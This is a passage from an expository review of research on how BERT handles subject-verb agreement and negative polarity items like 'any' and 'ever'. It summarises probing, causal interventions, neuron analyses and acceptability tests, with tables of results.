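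This may explain why the study disagrees with two others. Goldberg's much higher nonce scores came from sentences that don't always contain an attractor. Wei and colleagues report an error rate of 15.2% for nonce sentences with one distracting phrase between subject and verb. But they kept the original words next to the verb, and they used each context with both singular and plural subjects, so the intervening noun conflicted with the subject only about half the time. Even if all the errors came from the conflicting half, BERT would still have been right on about 70% of those sentences.

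The near-chance scores should be treated with some caution, however, because two of the nine nonce examples that Lasri and colleagues print contain mistakes. One marks "flows" as the correct verb for "The bombings that the tune picks", and the other has "the cage examine" inside its relative clause. Similar mistakes in the test data would push accuracy towards 50%. Some verbs also lack an object they need, as "reflects" arguably does in the example above.

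### How people handle the same kind of nonsense

If a general rule has to work equally well in meaningless sentences, people may not meet that standard either. In *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022) gave people and the smaller BERT sensible and meaningless sentences in the same nine patterns. This time they used transitive verbs only where the pattern supplied an object, and they removed rare words, words that could be either nouns or verbs, and sentences that happened to make sense. They analysed answers from 270 people, who saw both versions of a sentence and picked the more acceptable one.

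People did worse on meaningless sentences than on sensible ones in every pattern except the simplest, where the difference was too small to be reliable. The biggest drops were generally in patterns with an attractor. BERT was also less accurate on many of the patterns that people found difficult. Its accuracy on a pattern accounted for 61% of the variation in human accuracy on sensible sentences and 65% on meaningless ones. These figures are rough because there were only nine patterns, and they measure how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether BERT and people were equally accurate.

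BERT's accuracy generally fell more than people's on meaningless sentences that contained an attractor. People had more trouble than BERT with verbs inside an object relative clause, where the subject is right next to the verb but the sentence is hard to follow. This suggests that BERT relies more on nearby words, while people struggle with complicated structure in general.

Lasri and colleagues take the human errors as evidence that agreement depends on meaning. But people may know the rule and apply it less reliably to nonsense sentences. The same could be true of BERT, although its performance drops more than people's does.

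### A noisy rule or a partial one

Since a pure look-up table has been ruled out, BERT could have a general rule that it applies imperfectly, or it could have learned only part of the rule and rely on familiar words for the rest. The results for rare verbs with balanced forms favour the first explanation, because BERT fails on about as many sentences as its uncertainty about the words would predict.

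The failures with attractors are harder to explain this way. BERT chooses the correct verb form in simple nonsense sentences that use the same large vocabulary, so it must encode whether most of the words are singular or plural. Unfamiliar verbs also can't explain why earlier clauses interfered with agreement in Chaves and Richter's experiment, which used sensible sentences, because the verbs stayed the same. The interference did depend partly on the verb, since it didn't extend to "was" and "were".

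The noisy rule is difficult to refute if its defenders can reply that BERT picked the wrong noun as the subject, because almost any agreement error could be explained that way. Wei and colleagues' definition allows for such mistakes, and they say that their subject probe doesn't separate them from misjudging the noun's number. This explanation also makes the rule much less general. If BERT can find the subject across an attractor only when the surrounding words are familiar, its knowledge of agreement is partial in practice.

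Recent work on other models suggests that word-specific knowledge and abstraction need not be opposites. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed small left-to-right models through training. The models first preferred whichever verb form was more common, then became sensitive to the noun just before the verb, and later improved even on sentences with attractors. A preference for common forms can therefore be an early stage in learning agreement. BERT's errors on outnumbered verbs may be left over from that stage, although the study didn't include BERT.

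Knowledge of particular words can even help a model learn the agreement rule. Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, trained very small transformers on artificial English in which all the nouns in a sentence had the same number, so the training sentences never showed whether a verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. The models learned to make the verb agree with its subject, even in new noun–verb pairs, when each verb had some typical subjects but also occurred with many others. They did worse when the pairings were close to random or almost fixed. Typical pairs, such as dogs and barking, apparently help a model learn which noun goes with the verb, while variety keeps it from memorizing the pairs.

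Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, tested whether a model can learn a noun's number without help from the surrounding words. They gave two Qwen3-VL models, which process both images and text, a pair of new nouns. The captions were identical apart from the noun, and only the pictures showed whether there was one creature or several. Training changed only the vectors for the two nouns. Both models then chose the right verb more often than chance with up to three attractors, though less often than with real nouns. A model can thus depend partly on particular words and still apply agreement to a noun it has never seen with a verb that shows the noun's number.

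Running Wei and colleagues' subject probe on BERT, using nonsense sentences with attractors, would help decide between the two readings. If the probe could recover the subject's number at the blank while BERT predicted the wrong verb, BERT would have identified the subject but failed to use it. If the probe failed too, information about the subject would probably have been lost before BERT predicted a verb.

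## How BERT carries number from subject to verb

Even if a probe finds the subject's number at the blank, BERT may not be using it to choose the verb. Researchers have tested this by changing the number inside the model and checking whether the verb changes with it.

### What a probe leaves open

Suppose the vector at the blank had only two coordinates, and both were positive after a singular subject and negative after a plural one. A probe that used the first coordinate would identify the subject's number correctly every time. But if BERT's later layers used only the second, the probe would have found information that BERT doesn't use to choose the verb. Setting the first coordinate to zero would not change BERT's answers, but without the second it could no longer match the verb to the subject.

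Each vector in the smaller BERT has 768 coordinates, which leaves plenty of room for information the model doesn't use. A more powerful probe wouldn't show which information BERT uses, because the vectors together contain nearly everything in the original sentence. A powerful enough probe could extract almost any grammatical property from them. Millière therefore treats a probe's result as an upper bound on the information a model could be using.

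### Removing number at a chosen layer

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, tested the smaller BERT on the Wikipedia agreement sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They train a linear probe to tell singular from plural at one layer. It computes P(singular) = σ(θ·r + b), where r is the vector, θ and b are what the probe learns, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Only the part of r that lies along the direction θ affects the answer.
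2. They subtract that part: r′ = r − (θ·r / θ·θ) θ.
3. They train a new probe on the altered vectors and repeat the subtraction until no linear probe can recover number. This took between 1 and 70 directions, depending on the layer and the type of word.
4. They put the altered vector back into BERT and run the remaining layers. Then they measure how often BERT still prefers the right verb and how well a probe can recover number at the blank in later layers.

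Before any removal, probes could identify almost perfectly, in every layer, whether nouns and visible verbs were singular or plural. They could not do this at the blank at first, because the mask symbol is the same in every sentence, but the information built up there over the first seven layers.

This table gives the drop in agreement accuracy, in percentage points, when Lasri and colleagues removed number from the subject noun or from the blank:

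| Layer of removal | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject noun | 32 | 29 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

BERT's agreement depends on the number stored at the noun in the early layers and at the blank in the last few layers. Removing number from the blank in an early layer does little harm, presumably because the information can still reach the blank from other words. The later probes fit this account, since BERT's accuracy fell when number remained unrecoverable at the blank in the layers after the removal.

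A drop of about 30 points can be close to a total loss, because a model with no information about the subject could still beat 50% by always choosing singular or plural, whichever is more common in the sentences. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by at most 6 points in layer 0 and 1 point in any other layer, so deleting part of a vector doesn't by itself explain the larger drop.

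Probing alone can't show whether BERT uses a noun's number to choose the verb. The noun's vector in layer 12 still contains its number, and removing the number there lowers a probe's accuracy by 40 points but has no effect on BERT's choice of verb.

### Separate directions for nouns and verbs

Lasri and colleagues found that BERT encodes the singular-plural distinction along different directions for nouns and verbs. The probes' directions for the two were close to opposite in the first six layers and roughly at right angles in later layers. Words such as "hit", which can be a singular noun or a plural verb, may explain some of the early opposition.

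They then took the verb directions out of the subject noun and the noun directions out of the blank. Neither change hurt agreement.

A probe trained on nouns and verbs together identified the number of both almost perfectly. Removing its directions had an effect at the noun but little effect at the blank. Anyone who had trained only this probe might have concluded that BERT uses a general representation of number for agreement.

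### The route through other words

To trace how number gets from the subject to the blank, Lasri and colleagues set selected self-attention weights to zero, so that one word's vector could no longer use information from another's. Doing this in only one layer had almost no effect, so no single layer is essential to the transfer.

Blocking the blank from attending to the subject over several layers lowered accuracy by only about 10 points, and blocking layers 6 to 10 alone had nearly the full effect. Blocking every word from attending to the subject lowered accuracy by up to about 40 points, with the largest drop for layers 2 to 8. Most of the information therefore seems to reach the blank through other words. The broader block also hides everything else about the subject from the rest of the sentence, so some of the larger drop may have nothing to do with number.

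A transformer can carry number from subject to verb by a more direct route. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a small experiment with a two-layer transformer trained only on template agreement sentences. In three training runs, blocking the verb position's attention to the subject in one layer reduced accuracy to about 50%. A fourth run required blocking it in both layers. Probes also recovered information about hierarchical structure that the network didn't need for the task.

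### Reversing number instead of removing it

If accuracy falls after a removal, the procedure may have deleted the subject's number or damaged something else. Reversing the number is a stricter test, because general damage should push accuracy towards 50%, while a successful reversal should make BERT choose the wrong verb.

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tried this with template sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy". They found eight directions b_j that encode number and changed the vector h to

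h′ = h − α Σ_j (h·b_j) b_j

With α = 1, this removes number, and with α = 2 it gives the mirror image. The effects were largest with α = 5, which reverses each of the eight components and makes it four times as large.

When they changed every position in layer 8, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 15.4%. They got similar results with 25 other copies of BERT trained from different random starting values. The change had no measurable effect on how well BERT predicted words other than nouns and verbs. Changing those words along eight random directions instead multiplied BERT's perplexity by about 53.

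Changing only the subject's vector in layer 8 left accuracy at 57.5%. This average combines two very different kinds of sentences:

- In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the main verb should be singular. Reversing number at the subject alone, in any layer from 0 to 6, brought accuracy close to zero.
- In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", "admires" shows it too. Reversing number at the subject had no effect, even when Hao and Linzen reversed it at "admires" as well. By the middle layers, other positions also carried the information.

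The result for sentences without a second cue is hard to explain if number reaches the verb through other words. If those words already carried the number by layer 6, they should have kept some of the correct information. Wikipedia sentences are longer and contain more cues, which may explain the difference. The exaggerated reversal could also have outweighed the information the other words carried.

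In layers 10 to 12, directions learned from the subject no longer had any effect. A reversal in layer 12 using directions learned from the verb position cut accuracy to 7.6%. This agrees with Lasri and colleagues' finding that BERT needs information about number at the blank in the last layers and encodes number differently there.

### How far to trust these interventions

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared several methods on BERT, also using the Wikipedia agreement sentences. They used independently trained probes to check whether an intervention fully changed the subject's number (completeness) and left the number of a different noun just before the blank alone (selectivity). They combined the two scores into a measure of reliability:

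R = 2CS / (C + S)

No method was reliable in every layer. Methods that remove a property, including the one Lasri and colleagues used, were far less reliable than methods that switch it to the opposite value.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, show that repeated removal can delete too much. They used it to remove information about each word's grammatical relation, such as subject or object, from BERT's vectors. It deleted 779 directions and cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 9%. But deleting 779 random directions cut accuracy to 5%, so the drop is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. A more precise method deleted only 41 directions and reduced accuracy to 79%, while deleting 41 random directions had almost no effect.

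This problem is much less serious for the results on number. Lasri and colleagues removed at most 70 directions, and their random removals had almost no effect. Their method may still have left some number information behind, but in that case BERT depends on number even more than the accuracy drops suggest.

### Moving the verb into a relative clause

To choose a verb form, BERT needs to identify which noun the verb agrees with, as well as that noun's number. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the blank is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so the verb agrees with "skater". If the blank were inside the clause, its verb would agree with "officers". In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) changed BERT's information about whether the blank was inside the clause, without changing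 the sentence.

They first trained linear probes to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them. "Book" is inside one in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". Such pairs stopped the probes from relying on particular words. All the training verbs were in the past tense so that the probes wouldn't pick up number agreement.

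The probes gave eight directions w, each of length 1. Ravfogel and colleagues split the blank's vector h into the part along these directions and the remainder h_N. They then made two new vectors:

h_inside = h_N + α Σ_w |h·w| w
h_outside = h_N − α Σ_w |h·w| w

All eight probes classify a word with the first vector as inside a relative clause and a word with the second as outside. The main experiments used α = 4. BERT then completed its remaining layers and gave probabilities for "is" and "are", from which they calculated

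P(error) = P(wrong verb) / [P(wrong verb) + P(right verb)]

In sentences with an attractor, the smaller BERT's error probability was originally 8%. The "inside" vector raised it by up to 14 points, with the largest effect in layer 7. The "outside" vector lowered it by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error, but there was little room for improvement. In the sentences BERT originally got wrong, the "outside" vector lowered the error probability by up to 16 points.

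Ravfogel and colleagues also tested sentences in which the change shouldn't matter. They found no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause, as in "The bankers knew the officer ___ nice". Eight random directions sometimes had very small effects, but these didn't follow the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, so BERT's information about clause boundaries is partly shared across clause types.

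The effect appeared only in layers 5 to 8, although probes could distinguish inside from outside with over 90% accuracy in every layer after the input. According to Lasri and colleagues' results, number information is still reaching the blank in these layers. The larger BERT also showed the effect in its middle layers, but a tiny two-layer version didn't show it.

A model that matched the verb to the first noun wouldn't respond to this intervention, so BERT must use some information about clause boundaries. But BERT still usually preferred the right verb, with an error probability of about 22%. Either the eight directions capture only part of what BERT encodes about the clause, or BERT also uses other cues, such as word order. The result is consistent with BERT applying a structural rule alongside shortcuts, but it doesn't explain why agreement errors depend on particular words.

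### Agreement neurons

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, looked at single coordinates, or neurons, instead of directions. The smaller BERT has 9,984 of them, 768 in the input layer and in each of the 12 layers above it. For a prompt with a singular subject, such as "The doctor near the cars ___ it", they calculated

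y = P(plural verb) / P(singular verb)

They then ran the model on "The doctors near the cars ___ it", copied one neuron's value from that run into the original run, and calculated y again. The neuron's effect is the relative change in y. If y rises from 0.1 to 0.3, for example, the effect is 2.

They tested BERT, multilingual BERT and masked models for French, German, Dutch and Finnish. In every language, the effects followed one pattern across the layers when the verb was next to its subject and a different one when other words came between them. In English, the 30 most influential neurons in multilingual BERT overlapped considerably between constructions, but had almost no overlap with the neurons that mattered most for common word pairs such as "police officer".

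The overlap fell somewhat when Mueller and colleagues replaced the nouns and verbs with shorter, more common ones, so some of these neurons may respond partly to particular words. They were also limited to testing single-token words.

Multilingual BERT seldom used the same top neurons for different languages. XGLM, a multilingual left-to-right model, had significantly more overlap between languages. But this comparison covers only 30 neurons at a time, and languages could still share a direction spread over many neurons.

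Mueller and colleagues also changed neurons in groups, starting with the most influential. For simple English agreement, the combined effect was largest when they changed 5.8% of the neurons in BERT, 8.7% in multilingual BERT and 25% in GPT-2. In multilingual BERT the effect peaked at about 340, but fell to nearly zero when they changed all the neurons, because many others weakly favoured the wrong verb. They conclude that tests of behaviour may underestimate how sensitive masked models are to syntax. That may be true of the strength of a preference, but it needn't affect accuracy, since multilingual BERT was right every time on simple English sentences in the earlier template tests.

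In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that different grammatical rules share. They studied seven left-to-right models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each BLiMP paradigm, they switched off the 1% of neurons that responded most differently to good and bad sentences. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for a random 1%, though the drop ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 20.9 in another. Subject-verb, determiner-noun and reflexive agreement shared more of these neurons with each other than with other kinds of grammar.

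### Whether probe scores predict grammatical performance

If probes measure grammatical knowledge, models with better probe scores should also do better on minimal pairs. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Most were left-to-right models, such as GPT-2 and Llama. The set also included two relatives of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, but not BERT itself.

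Their probes tried to recover which words in a sentence depend on each other grammatically. One of them estimates the distance between two words in the sentence's dependency tree from their vectors h_i and h_j:

distance(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Here B is a matrix that the probe learns. The score is the share of the correct links that appear in the tree joining the words with the shortest total distance. Agarwal and colleagues then checked whether a model's average score predicted its accuracy on BLiMP.

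None of the three syntax probes significantly predicted overall accuracy. The distance probe explained about 5% of the variation in overall accuracy between models, and less than 1% of the variation in accuracy on subject-verb agreement. Two probes predicted accuracy on reflexives and similar pronouns. But a control probe, trained only on similarities in word meaning, predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, so it may mean little when a probe predicts accuracy on a single type of grammar test.

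They also compared results sentence by sentence. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", a model should need the link between "prints" and "aggravate" to choose the verb. Yet in three of the four difficult paradigms they examined, finding the critical link coincided with choosing the right sentence in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models.

This is good evidence against using syntax-probe scores to rank models by their grammar, but weaker evidence that the syntactic information the probes recover is irrelevant to the models' choices. The study covered only 32 models, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship, and most of them do well on BLiMP, which leaves little variation to predict. The probes also recovered whole sentence structures rather than a subject's number, all the sentences were in English, and Agarwal and colleagues didn't intervene on any model.

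They argue that their negative result "preempts" the question of whether models use what probes find, but the experiments on BERT suggest otherwise. The models could all encode clause boundaries well enough for most sentences, and all use them, yet differ in accuracy for another reason, such as how well each handles rare verbs.

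## Five ways of testing where "any" and "ever" are allowed

A model has to find the right noun to choose a verb form. Judging a sentence with "any" or "ever" takes three steps: recognizing the NPI, recognizing a licensor, and working out whether the NPI is in the licensor's scope. The 2019 study by Warstadt and colleagues, which contains the examples about Mary and the cookies, tested the larger BERT on all three by applying five methods to one collection of sentences. One method suggested that BERT's knowledge was almost perfect, while others showed clear gaps.

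### Sentences in sets of eight

Their templates produced 136,000 sentences from a vocabulary of more than 1,000 items. The sentences cover nine licensing environments, shown here with "any" as the NPI (three examples are shortened):

| Environment | Licensor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | rarely | The guests who rarely love any actors had left libraries. |
| Conditionals | if | If the pedestrian passes any schools, the senator will talk. |
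| Determiner negation | no | No customers thought that any dancers bought the dish. |
| Sentential negation | not | These drivers have not thought that any customers have lied. |
| "Only" | only | Only the children have known any dancers. |
| Quantifiers | every | Every actress who was talking about any high schools criticizes the children. |
| Embedded questions | whether | The boys wonder whether the doctors went to any art galleries. |
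| Simple questions | question form | Has the guy worked with any teenagers? |
| Superlatives | nicest | The teenagers approach the nicest actress that any customers had criticized. |

The sentences come in sets of eight, which combine three features. A sentence has either a licensor or a similar word that doesn't license NPIs, such as "that" for "whether". It has either an NPI or a similar word that needs no licensor, such as "often" for "ever". And the NPI or its substitute is either inside or outside the scope of the licensor or its substitute. This is one set:

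| | Licensor | NPI | In scope | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | Those boys wonder whether the doctors ever went to an art gallery. |
| B | yes | yes | no | *Those boys ever wonder whether the doctors went to an art gallery. |
| C | yes | no | yes | Those boys wonder whether the doctors often went to an art gallery. |
| D | yes | no | no | Those boys often wonder whether the doctors went to an art gallery. |
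| E | no | yes | yes | *Those boys say that the doctors ever went to an art gallery. |
| F | no | yes | no | *Those boys ever say that the doctors went to an art gallery. |
| G | no | no | yes | Those boys say that the doctors often went to an art gallery. |
| H | no | no | no | Those boys often say that the doctors went to an art gallery. |

Two sentences form a minimal pair if they differ in one feature and only one of them is acceptable. Each set contains five such pairs:

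- Scope: A / *B
- Licensor: A / *E
- NPI: D / *B, G / *E and H / *F

The sets for simple questions have only four sentences, with two pairs, because a question's scope covers the whole sentence. Simple questions also have no licensor word. "Has the guy worked with any teenagers?" and "*The guy has worked with any teenagers" contain the same words in a different order.

The five methods differ in how much training they add and in what counts as a correct answer:

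| Method | Added training | Correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability classification | BERT and a classifier | the label for a single sentence is right |
| Absolute pairs | the same | both labels in a pair are right |
| Gradient pairs | the same | the acceptable sentence gets the higher score |
| Cloze test | none | the acceptable word gets the higher probability |
| Probing | a small classifier only | the classifier identifies a feature, such as scope |

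### Labelling single sentences

For the classification test, Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned BERT (trained it further on labelled examples). They added a classifier that takes BERT's last-layer vector for a special symbol at the start of the input and labels the sentence acceptable or unacceptable.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. Five of the eight sentences in a set are acceptable, so a classifier that accepted everything would be right 62.5% of the time. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient instead:

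MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, respectively, that the classifier labels correctly. FP is the number of unacceptable sentences it labels acceptable, and FN is the number of acceptable sentences it labels unacceptable. A score of 1 means every label is right, 0 means the labels are unrelated to the correct ones, and −1 means every label is wrong.

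It helps to know how some simple rules would score on the set above:

| Rule | Mistakes | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | B, E, F | 62.5% | 0 |
| Reject every sentence with an NPI | A | 87.5% | 0.77 |
| Accept an NPI if the sentence has a licensor anywhere | B | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| Accept an NPI if a licensor comes before it | none | 100% | 1 |

When Warstadt and colleagues trained and tested BERT on the same environment, it scored 1.0 on all nine environments. As the last row shows, a model can get a perfect score on sets like this one from word order alone, without any knowledge of scope.

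They also trained BERT on eight environments and tested it on the ninth. Its scores fell in every environment but stayed above 0.9 on conditionals and sentential negation. A classifier that rejects all NPIs or ignores word order could not score that high, so BERT must have generalized to a kind of licensor missing from its training examples.

On simple questions the score was only 0.58. A classifier would get exactly this score if it rejected both of the sentences with an NPI in every set of four and accepted the other two:

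MCC = (2 × 1 − 0 × 1) / √(2 × 3 × 1 × 2) = 0.58

Other combinations of errors could produce the same figure. But this one is plausible, because a simple question contains no licensor word, so a classifier that had learned to rely on such words would classify "any" there as unacceptable.

Warstadt and colleagues compared BERT with a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. It represents each word with a ready-made vector of 300 numbers, keeps the highest value in each position across the words, and passes the result to a small classifier. Sentences A and B contain the same words, so the bag-of-words model has to give them the same label, and it can't score above 0.77 on sets like this one. BERT did better than this model in every training setup.

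One of these setups trained BERT on CoLA, a corpus of more than 10,000 example sentences from the linguistics literature, labeled for acceptability. BERT did worse on most of the nine environments than when it was trained on the generated NPI sentences, but better on 104 handwritten sentences from a study by Wilcox and colleagues. In some of the handwritten sentences, an NPI follows its licensor but is outside the licensor's scope. BERT may have done worse on the handwritten set after training on the generated sentences because it had learned a word-order rule, which would fail in these cases.

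Earlier work suggested that other kinds of training might help, so Warstadt and colleagues first trained some copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and others to assign detailed grammatical categories to words. Neither gave a clear benefit. When they trained models on one environment and tested them on another, plain BERT did better than both variants on seven of the nine environments and about as well on the other two.

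### Two correct labels or one correct ranking

The classifier gives each sentence a score and labels it acceptable if the score is above a threshold. Suppose it gives "Has the guy worked with any teenagers?" a 40% chance of being acceptable and "*The guy has worked with any teenagers" a 5% chance. It rejects both, so it fails the absolute test, but it passes the gradient test because it ranks the acceptable sentence higher. A classifier that passes the absolute test on a pair always passes the gradient test too.

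For pairs that differ in the NPI, BERT and the bag-of-words model were both almost perfect on both measures. These pairs are easy because the unacceptable sentence is always the one with the NPI. A classifier could get them all right by rejecting every sentence with "any" or "ever", without checking whether the NPI is licensed.

The licensor and scope pairs are harder because both sentences contain an NPI. BERT was again nearly perfect at ranking the sentences in each pair, but the bag-of-words model was not. Both models did worse when they had to label both sentences correctly.

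BERT therefore usually scored the better sentence higher, but its threshold didn't always fall between the two scores. A threshold that suits one environment may be too high or too low for another. Ranking avoids this problem because anything that raises or lowers both scores equally leaves their order unchanged. Hu and colleagues make a similar argument about sentence probabilities. But BERT ranks the sentences almost perfectly, which hides differences between environments that the other methods reveal.

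Newer models also do better at ranking paired NPI sentences than at separating good sentences from bad ones across pairs. Wang and colleagues tested six left-to-right models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On BLiMP's NPI sentences, the models' probabilities ranked 67% to 72% of pairs correctly, but separated good from bad unmatched sentences with a score of 0.56 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained to detect scrambled sentences did better on both measures, at 80% to 91% and 0.70 to 0.81. A model's vectors can therefore contain a clearer distinction between good and bad sentences than its probabilities show.

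### What BERT knew before the extra training

A fine-tuned model's score reflects both what BERT learned in pretraining and what it learned from the new examples. The perfect scores within one environment show that BERT can learn the pattern from 10,000 labelled sentences, but not that it had already learned it before fine-tuning. One way to check would be to train a network of the same design, but with no earlier training on ordinary text, on the same sentences. Warstadt and colleagues didn't include this comparison. The bag-of-words model is no substitute because it couldn't learn a word-order rule from any number of examples.

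The tests on an environment left out of training are better evidence. The eight training environments included no conditionals, so BERT's success with them probably depended on similarities between licensors that it had learned from ordinary text. But the added training still taught it to treat "any" and "ever" as suspect without a licensor. Testing whether BERT did this before any labelled training requires using its original word predictions.

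### Masking the NPI or the licensor

The cloze test does this. It needs pairs that differ in a single token, so Warstadt and colleagues couldn't use it for the scope pairs, in which a word moves, or for the licensor pair in the set above, in which "wonder whether" becomes "say that".

BERT chose correctly in 76% to 93% of the NPI pairs, depending on the environment. Its accuracy on the licensor pairs varied much more. It was especially high for conditionals, sentential negation and "only", but low for quantifiers and superlatives.

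The NPI figures are hard to interpret. The acceptable sentence always has the substitute, so a model that always preferred "often" to "ever" would score 100%. In the licensor pairs, the acceptable sentence always has the licensor, so a low score for "every" could be partly because words like "some" and "many" are more common in that position.

A better comparison keeps the word the same and changes its context, to see whether "ever" becomes more probable when there is a licensor. Shin, Yi and Song (2023), in *Investigating a neural language model's replicability of psycholinguistic experiments*, did this with the smaller BERT and 150 sets of three sentences. They masked "ever" and measured its surprisal, which is the negative log probability. A lower number means that BERT found "ever" more likely. The examples here are simplified:

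| Where "no" is | Example | Mean surprisal of "ever" |
|---|---|---|
| Main clause | No scandals that the politicians discuss have ever caused an outcry. | 1.3 |
| Relative clause | *The scandals that no politicians discuss have ever caused an outcry. | 10.6 |
| Absent | *The scandals that the politicians discuss have ever caused an outcry. | 12.2 |

Marvin and Linzen's LSTM did worse than chance on pairs like the first two sentences. For BERT, moving "no" into the relative clause typically made "ever" at least 600 times less probable, whichever of the usual logarithm bases was used to calculate surprisal. A misplaced "no" still helped slightly compared with no licensor at all. People reading such sentences quickly sometimes make a similar mistake, which psychologists call an NPI illusion.

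BERT's predictions for the licensor also depended on its position. With "ever" visible, BERT preferred "no" to "the" at the start of the main clause (2.1 against 4.5) but strongly preferred "the" in the relative clause (2.6 against 9.0). This is good evidence that BERT doesn't accept just any earlier "no". But the correctly placed "no" in these sentences is always the first word, so BERT could also get these results by associating "ever" with a "no" at the start of the sentence.

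Shin and colleagues then removed the relative clause and tried different opening words in sentences such as "No scandals have ever generated a large public outcry":

| Opening word | Surprisal of "ever" | Surprisal of the opening word |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Few | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Only | 1.3 | 7.4 |
| The | 11.9 | 9.5 |

BERT gives "ever" about the same probability after "only" as after "few", but when the opening word is masked, it gives "only" a much lower probability than "few". Shin and colleagues point out that "ever" needs a licensor, though a licensor can appear without "ever". Masking "ever" therefore mostly shows whether BERT treats it as acceptable in that context, while masking the opening word shows which licensor fits best.

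They doubt that word frequency explains the result for "only", because "only" and "ever" predicted each other about equally well in a corpus sample. But this check doesn't measure how often sentences begin with "only" and a plural noun. Warstadt and colleagues' licensor scores could depend on frequency in the same way.

### Reading scope from BERT's vectors

For the probing test, Warstadt and colleagues trained probes to identify the three features, using the original BERT as well as the fine-tuned versions.

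The bag-of-words model was nearly perfect at detecting licensors and NPIs, which only requires recognizing words. The original BERT was also close to perfect at detecting licensors. It was better than the bag-of-words model at detecting scope, but its scores varied across environments and improved after fine-tuning on NPI sentences. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that BERT detects NPIs and licensors better than it detects the licensors' scope.

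This seems to conflict with BERT's near-perfect ranking of scope pairs. One reason may be that the probe has a different task, which is to detect whether "often" is inside the clause that "that" introduces in sentences G and H, where its position doesn't affect acceptability. BERT could distinguish A from B without keeping this information for every sentence. The ranking results also come from models already trained on acceptability labels, whereas the original BERT, which had the weak scope results, had no such training.

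A failed probe is also weak evidence that information is missing. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that when a linear probe fails, it shows only that a linear probe can't extract the property from where the researchers looked. Information about scope could be in the vector for "ever" even if it is hard to find in a vector for the whole sentence.

High probe scores also need careful interpretation, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*. In one case from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy but also reached 71.2% on labels assigned to words at random. In the tests of "any" and "ever", the bag-of-words baseline already shows that detecting a licensor doesn't require grammar.

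### Which low scores reflect the sentences

Warstadt and colleagues checked 500 of their sentences with English speakers in the United States. Twenty people rated each sentence from 1 to 6, and a rating of 4 or more counted as acceptance. The majority agreed with the label on 82.8% of the sentences, but the figure hides large differences between environments. The last column of this table converts the people's verdicts into Matthews correlations, so that they are comparable with BERT's scores:

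| Environment | Acceptable sentences that people accepted | Unacceptable sentences that people accepted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded questions | 98% | 8% | 0.90 |
| "Only" | 90% | 6% | 0.83 |
| Determiner negation | 90% | 11% | 0.78 |
| Simple questions | 96% | 33% | 0.69 |
| Superlatives | 75% | 8% | 0.65 |
| Adverbs | 70% | 8% | 0.60 |
| Conditionals | 88% | 38% | 0.52 |
| Sentential negation | 80% | 28% | 0.52 |
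| Quantifiers | 55% | 4% | 0.51 |

People accepted only 55% of the quantifier sentences that were meant to be acceptable, and NPIs can't be the whole reason. The percentages are consistent with a sample of eight sets, in which people rejected 18 of the 40 acceptable sentences. Only one acceptable sentence in each set contains an NPI, so if the sample was balanced, at least 10 of the 18 rejected sentences had none. People probably found the sentences awkward or implausible.

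Differences between licensors don't explain the pattern well either. Giannakidou and Etxeberria (2018), in *Assessing the Role of Experimental Evidence for Interface Judgment*, describe a scale on which negation is the strongest licensor, words like "few" are weaker, and questions are among the weakest. Yet people accepted the acceptable sentences more often when the licensor was a question than when it was "not".

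Quantifiers, adverbs and superlatives had the lowest acceptance rates. In the probing test, models also did poorly on each of these environments after training on the other eight, and BERT's cloze scores were low for two of them. Awkward sentences may well have contributed to these low scores, since they also make a masked word harder to predict. But awkwardness can't be the only cause, because both sentences in a pair are usually about equally awkward.

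BERT's low score on simple questions, 0.58, more likely reflects its difficulty with a licensor that isn't a word, since people accepted 96% of the acceptable sentences there. People scored only 0.69 themselves, but that was because they accepted three of the nine unacceptable sentences in the sample.

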